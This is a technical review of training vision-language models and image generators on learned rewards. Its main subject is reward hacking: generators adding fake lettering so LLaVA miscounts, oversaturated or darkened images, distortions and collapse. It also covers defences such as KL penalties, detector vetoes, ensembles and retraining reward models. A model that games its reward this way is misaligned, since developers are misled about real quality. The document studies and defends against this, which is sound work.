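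The object-naming results also depend on what counts as correct. "Bird" is a true answer for a hummingbird, but the test accepts only the exact ImageNet class, and the judge learned from ImageNet labels how specific an answer should be. On ChartQA, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 85.9%, but *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured 85.7% for the same model with no extra training. Much of that gain probably comes from different prompts or answer formats.

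The judge's ranking of answers mattered. When the researchers shuffled its scores among the answers to each question, accuracy on OCR-VQA, measured by a vote over 32 samples, fell from 74.3% to 51.8%. Training also did more than select from the model's original answers. Before training, only 64.6% of OCR-VQA questions had a correct answer among 32 samples, so even a perfect judge choosing from those samples couldn't have reached 74.3%. For naming objects, however, training and having the judge pick from the original samples both scored 61.0%.

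### A frozen copy as the judge

Wu and colleagues used no labels. Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the reward is an answer's vote share multiplied by a factor that depends on the judge's score. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on two mathematics benchmarks from 22.7% to 27.6%, compared with 24.5% for majority voting. With the judge's score alone as the reward, the average reached 24.2%, training became unstable, and responses grew noticeably longer.

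With the published settings, the factor ranges from about 0.94 to 1.03. The model writes eight responses per question, so if four give one answer and three give another, the judge can't reverse their order. It can only break ties and distinguish between responses with the same answer. The gain therefore can't come from the judge overruling a wrong majority. Some of it comes from a gentler update rule that lets the model keep producing alternative answers.

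Wu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of ten sampled answers was correct. The rate was 57% before training, 48% after majority voting and 54% with their method. Majority voting improved the model's typical answer but removed some of the correct answers it had occasionally found. A frozen judge can't drift along with the answer model, but it doesn't improve either, and the researchers say its ability limits further progress.

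### Plateaus and collapse

Performance that has plateaued often declines with longer training. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from text-only language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of input. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that rewarding agreement makes a model converge on its initial majority answer, and that sampling more randomly changes how fast the model collapses but doesn't prevent it. A fixed bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse, but only if developers add the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

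The order matters because a bonus added after the division can be too small to offset the penalty for a rare answer. If 31 of 32 answers agree and earn a reward of 1 while the other earns 0, the odd answer has an advantage of −5.57, and adding a bonus of 2 after the division only raises it to −3.57. If the bonus is added first, the odd answer earns 2 and the others earn 1, so its advantage becomes +5.57. Adding the bonus first keeps the answers varied, but it can also favor a rare answer that is no better than the others.

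*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that collapse worsened as the number of training problems grew, because updates on different problems push the model in a shared direction. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), using 16 or more samples per question made collapse happen sooner.

Rewarding a model's confidence instead of agreement among its answers has given mixed results. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that one such reward, self-certainty, was stable but had little benefit. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training with self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps, even on a model that stayed stable with majority voting. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), confidence rewards shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100,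 because shorter responses scored as more certain.

VLMs can also fail by paying too little attention to the image. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study in which this happened while rewards for consistency increased agreement between a VLM's answers. A model can be perfectly consistent by always giving the answer that the question's wording suggests.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) builds training data from programs instead of relying on the model's verdicts. The model finds the kinds of chart it draws or reads badly and writes code to produce new examples. Running the code ensures the data is correct. This checked data accounted for most of the gain. After two rounds, targeting the model's weaknesses added 0.6% on one benchmark and 1.7% on another, compared with spreading the same amount of data evenly. The method suits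 charts because code can draw them exactly, but ordinary photographs are not generated by code.

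## Training image generators on model rewards, and how they exploit them

Pixels, unlike an answer model's words, can change by tiny amounts, so developers of image generators can often calculate which small changes to a picture would raise its score. They can also use reinforcement learning, as with answer models. Both methods improve generators, but both also tend to produce pictures that score well because of the scorer's mistakes.

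### Two routes from the reward to the generator

The direct method uses the scorer's gradient. If the scorer is a neural network such as HPSv2, we can calculate how each pixel affects the score, and then how each of the generator's weights does. Training then moves the weights in the direction that raises the score fastest. ReFL, from the ImageReward paper, stops the generator at a random late step, has it predict the finished picture in one jump, and uses the gradient of that prediction's score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which scores the finished picture instead. Sending the gradient back through all 50 generation steps raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.303. Sending it through only the last step worked better, raising the score to 0.347, partly because gradients can become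 unstable over many steps.

DRaFT, which trains a generator by following the reward model's gradient, raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an early reinforcement learning method. But following a network's gradient is also the standard way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the network. Clark and colleagues deliberately used this method to train a generator to make pictures from the prompt "mouse" that a classifier would label as a cat. When the reward is a preference score, the same method finds patterns that raise the score, whether or not people like them. For this reason, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) calls direct optimisation risky when the reward model is imperfect.

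Much of the gain from training on a scorer may be specific to that scorer. The best version of DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084 when it trained on HPSv2, but by only 0.018 when it trained on PickScore. Both scorers were trained on human choices between images, so a real improvement should raise both scores.

The reinforcement learning route needs only the score, so it works with scorers that provide no convenient gradient, such as an object detector or a VLM's written verdict. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each generation step as a decision and makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. Unlike the direct route, DDPO can learn to exploit a flaw in the scorer only after the generator happens to produce an image that triggers it.

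### Early cases

Black and colleagues trained an image generator to follow prompts by having LLaVA describe each image and rewarding similarity between the description and the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator began adding text to the image that resembled the requested number. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA took its count from the lettering, so the image was rewarded as if it showed six turtles.

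Another reward in the same paper was the compressed image's file size, which the generator eventually maximised by producing noise. The researchers had no general way to prevent this. For their published examples, they looked through each model's saved versions and picked the last one before the images got worse.

When Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train an image generator on an aesthetic score, with the names of 45 animals as prompts, the pictures improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the scorer's units during training did not prevent this loss of diversity.

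Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it follows from maximising the expected reward, even with a good scorer. Suppose a generator can draw 100 excellent pictures of a wolf, and one scores 0.001 higher than the rest. The generator gets the highest average reward by drawing that one every time. Disabling parts of the scorer may change which picture scores highest, but repeating that picture would still maximise the reward. This argument is convincing for any reward that scores one image at a time, since variety is a property of a set of images. A better scorer of this kind would improve the repeated picture but not restore variety.

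### Four rewards and a shared failure

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different rewards affect Janus-Pro, a generator that produces images token by token. They used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and trained for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPSv2; the object detector Grounding DINO; HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO; and ORM, a VLM that others had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

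| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Preference, aesthetics | Object detection, prompt match | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Object detection | Preference, aesthetics, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Prompt match | Preference, aesthetics, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
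| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Both rewards, more moderately | Less clear | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

These features follow from what each reward measures. A detector finds a handbag more easily against a plain wall than in a crowded market, so plain backgrounds raise the detector's score. The HPSv2 run also became unstable, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Hong and colleagues used PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward only for monitoring, and none of these scores rose consistently under any of the four rewards.

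All four rewards also led to distorted objects. The generators drew bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. An object detector can still recognise a bent racket as a racket, and a preference score may depend more on the picture's colours. None of the rewards reliably penalised such distortions, so training was unlikely to remove them.

### The test on 202 image pairs

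To check that explanation, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible artefacts, and recorded which image each scorer rated higher. Choosing the clean image counts as 1 point and a tie as half a point, so guessing would average 0.50.

| Scorer | Chose clean image | Tied | Chose distorted image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
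| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error around 0.50 is about 7 points, so HPSv2's result is no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score did worse than guessing, so training on it could encourage distortions. ORM and Grounding DINO have averages similar to HPSv2's, but each tied on more than 70% of pairs and was right on more than 70% of the rest. In GRPO, they would usually provide no signal against a distortion, while HPSv2 would reward the distorted image almost half the time.

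Hong and colleagues built their own scorer, ArtifactReward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the normalised probability of "no", and the VLM's weights are unchanged. The researchers started with a one-sentence question, tested it on about 200 labelled images, and used a language model to rewrite it based on the mistakes. They then repeated the process with the best versions. One final version names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

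The 0.80 figure may be too high, because the paper doesn't state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question. ArtifactReward scored the distorted image higher in 39 pairs, and a long training run could make that kind of distortion more common.

### What ArtifactReward changed in training

Hong and colleagues repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table shows realism on WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades.

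| Original reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every case. Aesthetic ratings usually fell when HPSv2 was part of the reward, and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less saturated colours. For the 1B model trained on HPSv2 alone, the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. That model's faithfulness score rose from 0.757 to 0.930 on EvalAlign, which grades images with a VLM fine-tuned on human annotations. Gains were smaller on a third benchmark, where the overall score of the 7B model trained on the combined reward fell very slightly.

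Model judges produced all of these results, and the table gives a reason for caution. GPT-4o rated the 1B model's images as more realistic after HPSv2 training, although Hong and colleagues describe those images as oversaturated and distorted. The untrained model's images may have been even worse, or GPT-4o may have scored polish as realism. It had done little better than chance at identifying impossible body poses. If Qwen and GPT-4o miss the same distortions, ArtifactReward won't penalise them and the benchmark won't count them. The improvement is probably real, because differently built judges agree on it, but measuring its size would require people to compare the images.

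### How small score differences lead to exploitation

GRPO itself may be one cause of reward hacking. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and on UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated around step 160 while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, they gradually became unnaturally dark.

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to what they call an "illusory advantage". Images generated from the same prompt often receive almost the same score, but GRPO gives these small differences as much influence as large ones.

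Even a tiny bias in the scorer can steer training if it is consistent. Suppose eight images are equally good, but the scorer rates the darker ones slightly higher. The darkest images then get the highest advantages in every such group, so the generator's images become darker.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in the group and uses each image's win rate as the reward:

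win rate = comparisons won / (group size − 1)

An image that beats five of the other seven has a win rate of 5/7 (0.71). GRPO turns the win rates into advantages as usual. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, the reasoning critic described earlier. Wang and colleagues also tested win rates calculated from ordinary UnifiedReward scores, which separates the effect of the formula from that of the judge. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements in 600 prompts.

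| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO did best on all four measures. Compared with training on UnifiedReward scores, it raised accuracy on lettering from 34.4% to 47.1% and on logical reasoning from 32.1% to 44.1%. Of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench, 5.1 points came from switching to the pairwise judge and only 0.7 from replacing scores with win rates.

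The explanation is also incomplete, because win rates don't stop GRPO from magnifying small differences between images. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the win rates run from 0 to 1 and the advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, however similar the images are. Converting scores to win rates also leaves the scorer's preferences unchanged, so if it always rates darker images higher, they will still win their comparisons. But win rates do limit the influence of outliers, since a single unusual raw score among eight can produce an advantage of up to 2.65. This may be why Wang and colleagues saw much less darkening with the converted scores.

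The method added a moderate amount of scoring time to each training step. Scoring took 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. The number of requests implies that the judge saw each pair in only one order, so position bias may have affected the win rates. The method tolerates some random errors. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of verdicts, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. This test does not cover consistent biases.

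### What a KL penalty does and what it costs

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and the training objective becomes:

objective = reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal solution multiplies each output's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose two pictures are equally likely at first and one scores 0.02 higher. That picture becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other if β is 0.01, but about 485 million times as likely if β is 0.001, so the model almost never generates the other. The penalty therefore limits the loss of diversity as well as the effect of a scorer's mistakes.

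In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, the penalty is simple to compute. Each generation step adds random noise around a predicted point, and the trained and starting models use the same amount of noise, so the divergence for a step is:

KL = (distance between the two predicted points)² / (2 × noise variance)

Doubling the distance quadruples the penalty. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. The quality scores come from a separate set of varied prompts.

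| Reward | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering accuracy | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering accuracy | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

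Programs score GenEval and lettering accuracy by checking the image, but training on these scores without the penalty still damaged overall image quality. A detector can correctly count four giraffes in an ugly picture. With the penalty, the generator learned the task almost as well and its images kept most of their quality. Training on PickScore without the penalty raised both quality scores, but different random seeds produced nearly identical images.

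The penalty's main drawback is longer training. Liu and colleagues also had to tune β, and some prompts still led to occasional reward hacking. Computing the penalty also requires the starting model's prediction at each step. The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, so learning to count giraffes incurs the same penalty as an equally large shift towards dark pictures.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping early works as well as a KL penalty. Black and colleagues cite evidence from language models that the two may be equivalent. Liu and colleagues found that they are not, since the penalised model eventually reached the full reward while keeping its quality. Clark and colleagues preferred a third method, which moves the model part of the way back toward its original state by multiplying the weights added during training by a constant below 1. This method needs only one training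 run. After training on HPSv2, it preserved PickScore better than either a KL penalty or early stopping, though this is fairly weak evidence because the two scorers are so similar.

### Monitoring a training run

A developer should first choose scorers that play no part in the reward and measure something different from it. In the Pref-GRPO results, a generator trained on HPSv2 improved on PickScore and Aesthetic Score, which would have suggested that the training had worked, but its UniGenBench and GenEval scores fell. PickScore is too similar to HPSv2 to be an independent check. A run that rewards a preference score needs an object detector or checklist as a monitor, and a run that rewards object accuracy needs a preference or quality score. An artefact detector is useful in either case.

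The next step is to plot the reward and the monitoring scores over time. The clearest warning is a reward that rises while a monitoring score falls. The plots should separate the types of prompt, since an average can hide a problem with one of them. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with four prompts, a separate aesthetic score showed significant over-optimisation only for "four wolves in the park", within 25,000 scored images.

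Human raters should also compare images from several checkpoints with images from the starting model. Suppose they prefer the trained model's images 58% of the time at step 100, 63% at step 200 and 52% at step 300, while the reward rises throughout. With 200 comparisons per checkpoint, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the rise from 58% to 63% could be chance. The fall from 63% to 52% is just large enough to be convincing, so the developer should go back to step 200.

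Some problems are easiest to spot by generating images from the same prompts and random seeds every 20 steps or so and viewing them in order. Checking every 200 steps would have missed the start of the HPSv2 collapse at step 160. Warning signs include stronger colours, darker pictures, emptier backgrounds, extra limbs and unrequested lettering. Some of the prompts should be for plain images, because DRaFT's generators added detail even when the prompt was for a simple drawing.

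Diversity has to be measured separately from quality. One way is to generate eight images per prompt with different seeds, convert them to vectors with an image encoder such as DINOv2, and average the cosine similarity over all 28 pairs. If the average rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training, the images are becoming more alike, even if every quality score is improving.

Developers should stop training when monitoring scores or human preferences decline over several checks, and keep the checkpoint from before the decline. Choosing a checkpoint by its monitoring scores favours checkpoints that those scores overrate, so the final comparison should use new prompts and human raters.

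## Combining rewards and blocking known exploits

Every reward misses some flaws, so developers often train on several at once. This helps little if all the rewards miss the same flaws. Hong and colleagues found that T2I-R1, an earlier recipe with four rewards, made images only slightly more realistic than their own run with two rewards. Adding their artefact detector raised T2I-R1's realism score from 0.495 to 0.558.

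Simply adding scores also favours whichever is easiest to raise. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) describes an image-editing model trained on two scores, one for carrying out the edit and one for consistency with the original picture. Consistency was much easier to improve, so the model learned to maximise it instead of making better edits.

### The parts of the Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues combined two rewards to train FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. Training with only the reward model built from about 5 million Arena votes produced a generator that beat the original in just 50.7% of comparisons, and its images increasingly left out things the prompt had requested. Training with only a checklist of requested content lowered the win rate to 36.6%, because the images lost detail and style. Training on both rewards raised the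 win rate to 58.9%.

The remaining problem was that the generator added unrequested objects. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a second checklist to check that the image contains no unrequested objects and follows any limits on style or background. When they applied it to every prompt, the generator began to remove harmless details too, in one case leaving a blank white background.

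They solved this with a gate that applies the second checklist only to prompts that demand strict adherence. A Gemini model classified 3,140 prompts as strict, 4,443 as neutral and 2,405 as open to embellishment. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, while a request for a top-down spaceship with no background is strict. In an audit of 400 prompts, the classifier agreed with people 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. People disagreed with 20 of the 120 strict labels, so the gate still penalises some legitimate additions.

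The scores have different scales, so Ban and colleagues subtract each score's batch average and divide by its standard deviation before adding them with equal weight. If preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and checklist scores have one of 0.1, a one-point lead in preference score counts as 0.5, and a lead of two checklist questions out of 20 counts as 1.

The training method, DiffusionNFT, then subtracts the prompt's average total reward, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Near-identical images therefore receive advantages close to zero, whereas GRPO would magnify their differences.

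### Why the detectors veto a score

After the first stage of training, the researchers examined 205 images that had lost to the original generator's and found two recurring exploits. The trained generator added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it tended towards photorealism even when the prompt named another style, such as storybook illustration.

Each exploit has its own detector. One uses a VLM to check whether an image contains garbled or meaningless text. The other uses the VLM to compare the new image with one from the original generator, in both orders, and pick which looks more like a photograph. It runs only when the prompt requests a non-photographic style.

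If a detector finds an exploit, it removes any positive preference score:

preference score after a veto = the lower of the original score and 0

If an image has normalised scores of 1.2 for preference, 0.5 for requested content and −0.2 for unwanted content, its total is 1.5. A veto changes the preference score from 1.2 to 0, so the total falls to 0.3. If the preference score had been −0.4, the veto would have changed nothing.

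With a veto, passing a detector adds no reward, so the generator gains only by avoiding the exploit in images that people would otherwise like. If images instead received an extra reward for passing the detectors, the generator could exploit the detectors too, for example by leaving out lettering that the prompt requested or by making every illustration look less like a photograph than it should.

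With the Arena reward model, the veto produced a generator that beat the original 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for an added reward. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. The researchers tried the added reward only at full weight, and a smaller weight might have narrowed the gap. At full weight, if 5% of images fail a detector and its score is normalised like the others, a failure counts as −4.4 and a pass as +0.2, so avoiding failures could outweigh the other rewards.

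The veto can also miss flawed images, because a preference score is positive if it exceeds the average for the whole 48-prompt batch, and Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts. If all the images for one prompt score below the batch average, the veto has no effect on them, and an image with garbled text can still score higher than the others. Subtracting each prompt's own average before applying the veto would fix this.

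### What the recipe achieved

The table shows how often each trained generator's images beat the original generator's. Rewards that include preference use the Arena reward model. The last column uses 791 prompts from MMRB2, which played no part in training or in choosing checkpoints.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | MMRB2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% | 33.6% |
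| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 52.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% | 55.6% |
| Stage 1: gated checklist added | 64.2% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Stage 2: vetoes added | 63.5% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| Stage 3: average of both models | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

Combining preference with a checklist of requested content clearly helps. The evidence for the gated checklist is weaker. It added 5.3 points according to Gemini but less than one point according to GPT-5.4 or on the MMRB2 prompts. With PickScore as the preference model, however, the improvement was 7.4 points according to GPT-5.4. Gating the checklist helped more consistently. Applying it to every prompt instead lowered the result from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena model and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore.

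The vetoes brought no overall gain. Stage 2 won more often than Stage 1 through clean lettering (9% of its wins, against 3% of Stage 1's), but overall it won slightly less often with Gemini as judge and slightly more often with GPT-5.4. The vetoes may fix the two exploits without improving the generator on average.

Two features of the tests make these percentages less certain. Gemini chose the best checkpoint of five from each run using the same 1,000 prompts that produced the main results, which favours checkpoints that Gemini overrates. Each recipe was also trained with only one random seed, so the published intervals, such as 61.7% to 66.6% for Stage 1, reflect the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs.

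Human ratings are better evidence. In blind comparisons on Arena, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1202, a gain of 69 points. Under the Elo formula, this corresponds to a win rate of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−69/400)) = 59.8%

The ratings have error margins of 14 and 13 points, so the gain is plausibly between 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 57% to 62%. Gemini's estimate of 66.0% therefore looks too high, although Arena's users wrote different prompts and compared the generator with many others.

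Stage 1 alone raised the human rating by 57 points to 1190. The rating rose another 12 points after Stages 2 and 3, which is within the margin of error, so the human ratings don't establish that those stages helped.

The researchers also applied Stage 1 to Ideogram-4, a stronger open generator. Training damaged its lettering, so they added a reward for matching the text requested in the prompt. Even with this reward, the model trained only on preferences won 26.6% of comparisons with the original, while the model trained with the full Stage 1 recipe won 55.3%. The full recipe raised Ideogram-4's Arena rating from 1204 to 1224, which implies a win rate of about 53%. The recipe evidently works on more than one generator, but it improved the stronger one much less.

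### How much preference data helps

Ban and colleagues repeated Stage 1 with earlier checkpoints of their reward model, which had seen fewer votes.

| Preference pairs seen | Wins against the original generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 pairs. The gain from 100,000 to 500,000 pairs is too small to distinguish from chance, and the final three points took more than 5 million additional pairs. PickScore, trained on about 500,000 older pairs, gave 58.1% with the same recipe, so a team without Arena's votes could still get useful results.

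### Averaging two trained models

Stage 3 needs no further training. In Stages 1 and 2, Ban and colleagues kept the generator's own weights fixed and trained a small set of add-on weights. They then averaged the changes that the add-on weights from each stage made to the generator. If the Stage 1 add-on weights raised a generator weight by 0.04 and the Stage 2 add-on weights lowered it by 0.02, that weight would be 0.01 higher in the combined model.

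The method worked because the two models had different faults. Stage 1 clearly lost to the original generator on 204 of 1,000 prompts and Stage 2 on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. The averaged model won 56% of comparisons on the prompts that only Stage 1 had lost and 40% on those that only Stage 2 had lost.

Averaging two checkpoints from the Stage 2 run gave 64.4%, compared with 66.0% for averaging Stages 1 and 2. With PickScore the difference was larger, at 56.1% against 62.6%. This suggests that combining different recipes matters more than averaging itself. However, averaging partly cancels changes that the two recipes don't share, which moves the model back towards the original. Clark and colleagues had found that shrinking the trained changes alone reduces reward hacking, so part of the benefit may come from this shrinkage.

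### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores for text. The simplest is the mean. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

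Suppose three models each give a good image a score of 0.8. They give a distorted image 0.6, 0.6 and 2.1, because one of them has a flaw that the generator has learned to exploit. The distorted image has the higher mean, 1.1 against 0.8, so training on the mean would reinforce it. Its lowest score is only 0.6, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ at 1 is also 0.6, which is the mean minus the variance of 0.5. The good image scores 0.8 by both methods, so both would favour it.

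The methods need several reward models with comparable scales, and every model has to score every output. Like panels of judges, they also fail when all the members make the same mistake. The Arena detectors avoid this problem for garbled text and photographic drift because they check for those faults directly, but they don't catch exploits that nobody has noticed.

### Pareto-guided optimal transport

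Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, replaced the weighted sum of rewards with a separate target for each prompt. They reason that some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so using the same target for every prompt will push some images past the scores that good pictures can earn. However, the target in the loss they criticise is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. A better version of their argument is that an ordinary reward sets no point at which the generator should stop raising its score, while a target taken from real samples sets one.

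The method first generates 50 images for each prompt and scores them with four reward models. It then keeps the images on the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. With two rewards, suppose image A scores 0.9 and 0.3, image B scores 0.6 and 0.8, and image C scores 0.5 and 0.6. B beats C on both, so the frontier is A and B.

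During training, optimal transport matches new images that fall below the frontier with points on it in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between their scores. An image with C's scores is a squared distance of 0.05 from B and 0.25 from A, so the method tends to move it towards B. The method then updates the generator using the reward models' gradients, as DRaFT does.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also inspects sample images for signs of reward hacking. Each reward model produces recognisable faults, such as vertical stripes and oversaturation for HPS or pixelated textures for CLIP. GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and each time training resumed from the checkpoint 100 steps earlier. The last phase used only ICT and HP, two scorers from the same group's earlier work, and took the best images from each new batch as targets.

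Ba and colleagues measured how often an image beat the original generator's image on every reward. With all four rewards, the rate was 17.1%, compared with at most 13.4% for weighted sums of the rewards and 13.7% for training on HP alone. Averaging four models, each trained on one reward, gave at most 11.2%. This averaging result differs from the Arena result, perhaps because each Arena model had already learned from a full set of rewards before averaging.

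People preferred the new method's images to those of the original generator in 76.3% of comparisons and to those from a weighted sum in 79.6%. They preferred them to images from HP alone in only 61.3%, so choosing a good scorer seems to explain much of the improvement. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/93, which suggests as few as 93 comparisons per row, although the study used 300 prompts. With 93 comparisons, the margin of error on the 61.3% would be about ten points.

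The method adds little computation. Finding the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer. The method requires reward models that provide gradients, and examples of each one's failures to show GPT-4o what to look for. GPT-4o matched expert judgments on 90.5% of 200 test cases, but it could easily miss an unfamiliar kind of failure.

### Retraining the reward model

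All these methods keep the reward models' weights fixed while the generator changes. Another approach is to retrain the reward models on the generator's new output. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes doing this with human labels. Its developers train the generator using the current reward models, have people compare the improved generator's images, train a new reward model that accounts for that generator's typical failures, and repeat. The paper reports better and more stable results but gives no figures for this step.

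*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the same cycle on small text models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Four rounds reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and most of the benefit came in the first three. Training the new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest ones. Restarting the text model from its original checkpoint each round was also safer, because a model that had already learned to exploit the reward often failed to recover. This suggests that developers should keep old labels and original checkpoints, though the experiment may not predict how large image generators behave.

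Frequently retraining the reward model can fail too. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator on a reward model that scores unfinished videos. With a fixed reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. Updating the reward model alongside the generator first raised the motion score to 90, but by step 750 it had fallen to 19. The videos had become almost still, which improved their scores for consistency between frames.

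Retraining failed because the generator's target score was still higher than either its own videos or real ones reached, so the reward kept driving it to change. Su and colleagues instead stopped rewarding a video once it scored as high as a real video for the same prompt, and they penalised features that differed from the real video's. They also trained the reward model to prefer good real videos to poor ones, to keep it from learning only to tell real videos from generated ones. At step 600, the motion score was 87, but image quality was 64.4, still below the original generator's 67.9. The stable version didn't run as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear whether it would have stayed stable.

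Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrain the reward model only when the generator's images have a higher average PickScore than a set of high-quality reference images. They assume that the generator is then exploiting PickScore, so they train the scorer to prefer the references.

Their generator, Stable Diffusion 3, reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 of one trained on the fixed scorer, but people preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. A KL penalty held the score to 21.84, barely above the original 21.70. Retraining didn't remove all of PickScore's bias, and people still rated the images' technical quality below that of the original generator. Mao and colleagues did better with a reward built on DINOv2, which they trained to distinguish the references from generated images. People preferred the resulting images to the original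 generator's on aesthetics, quality and prompt match.

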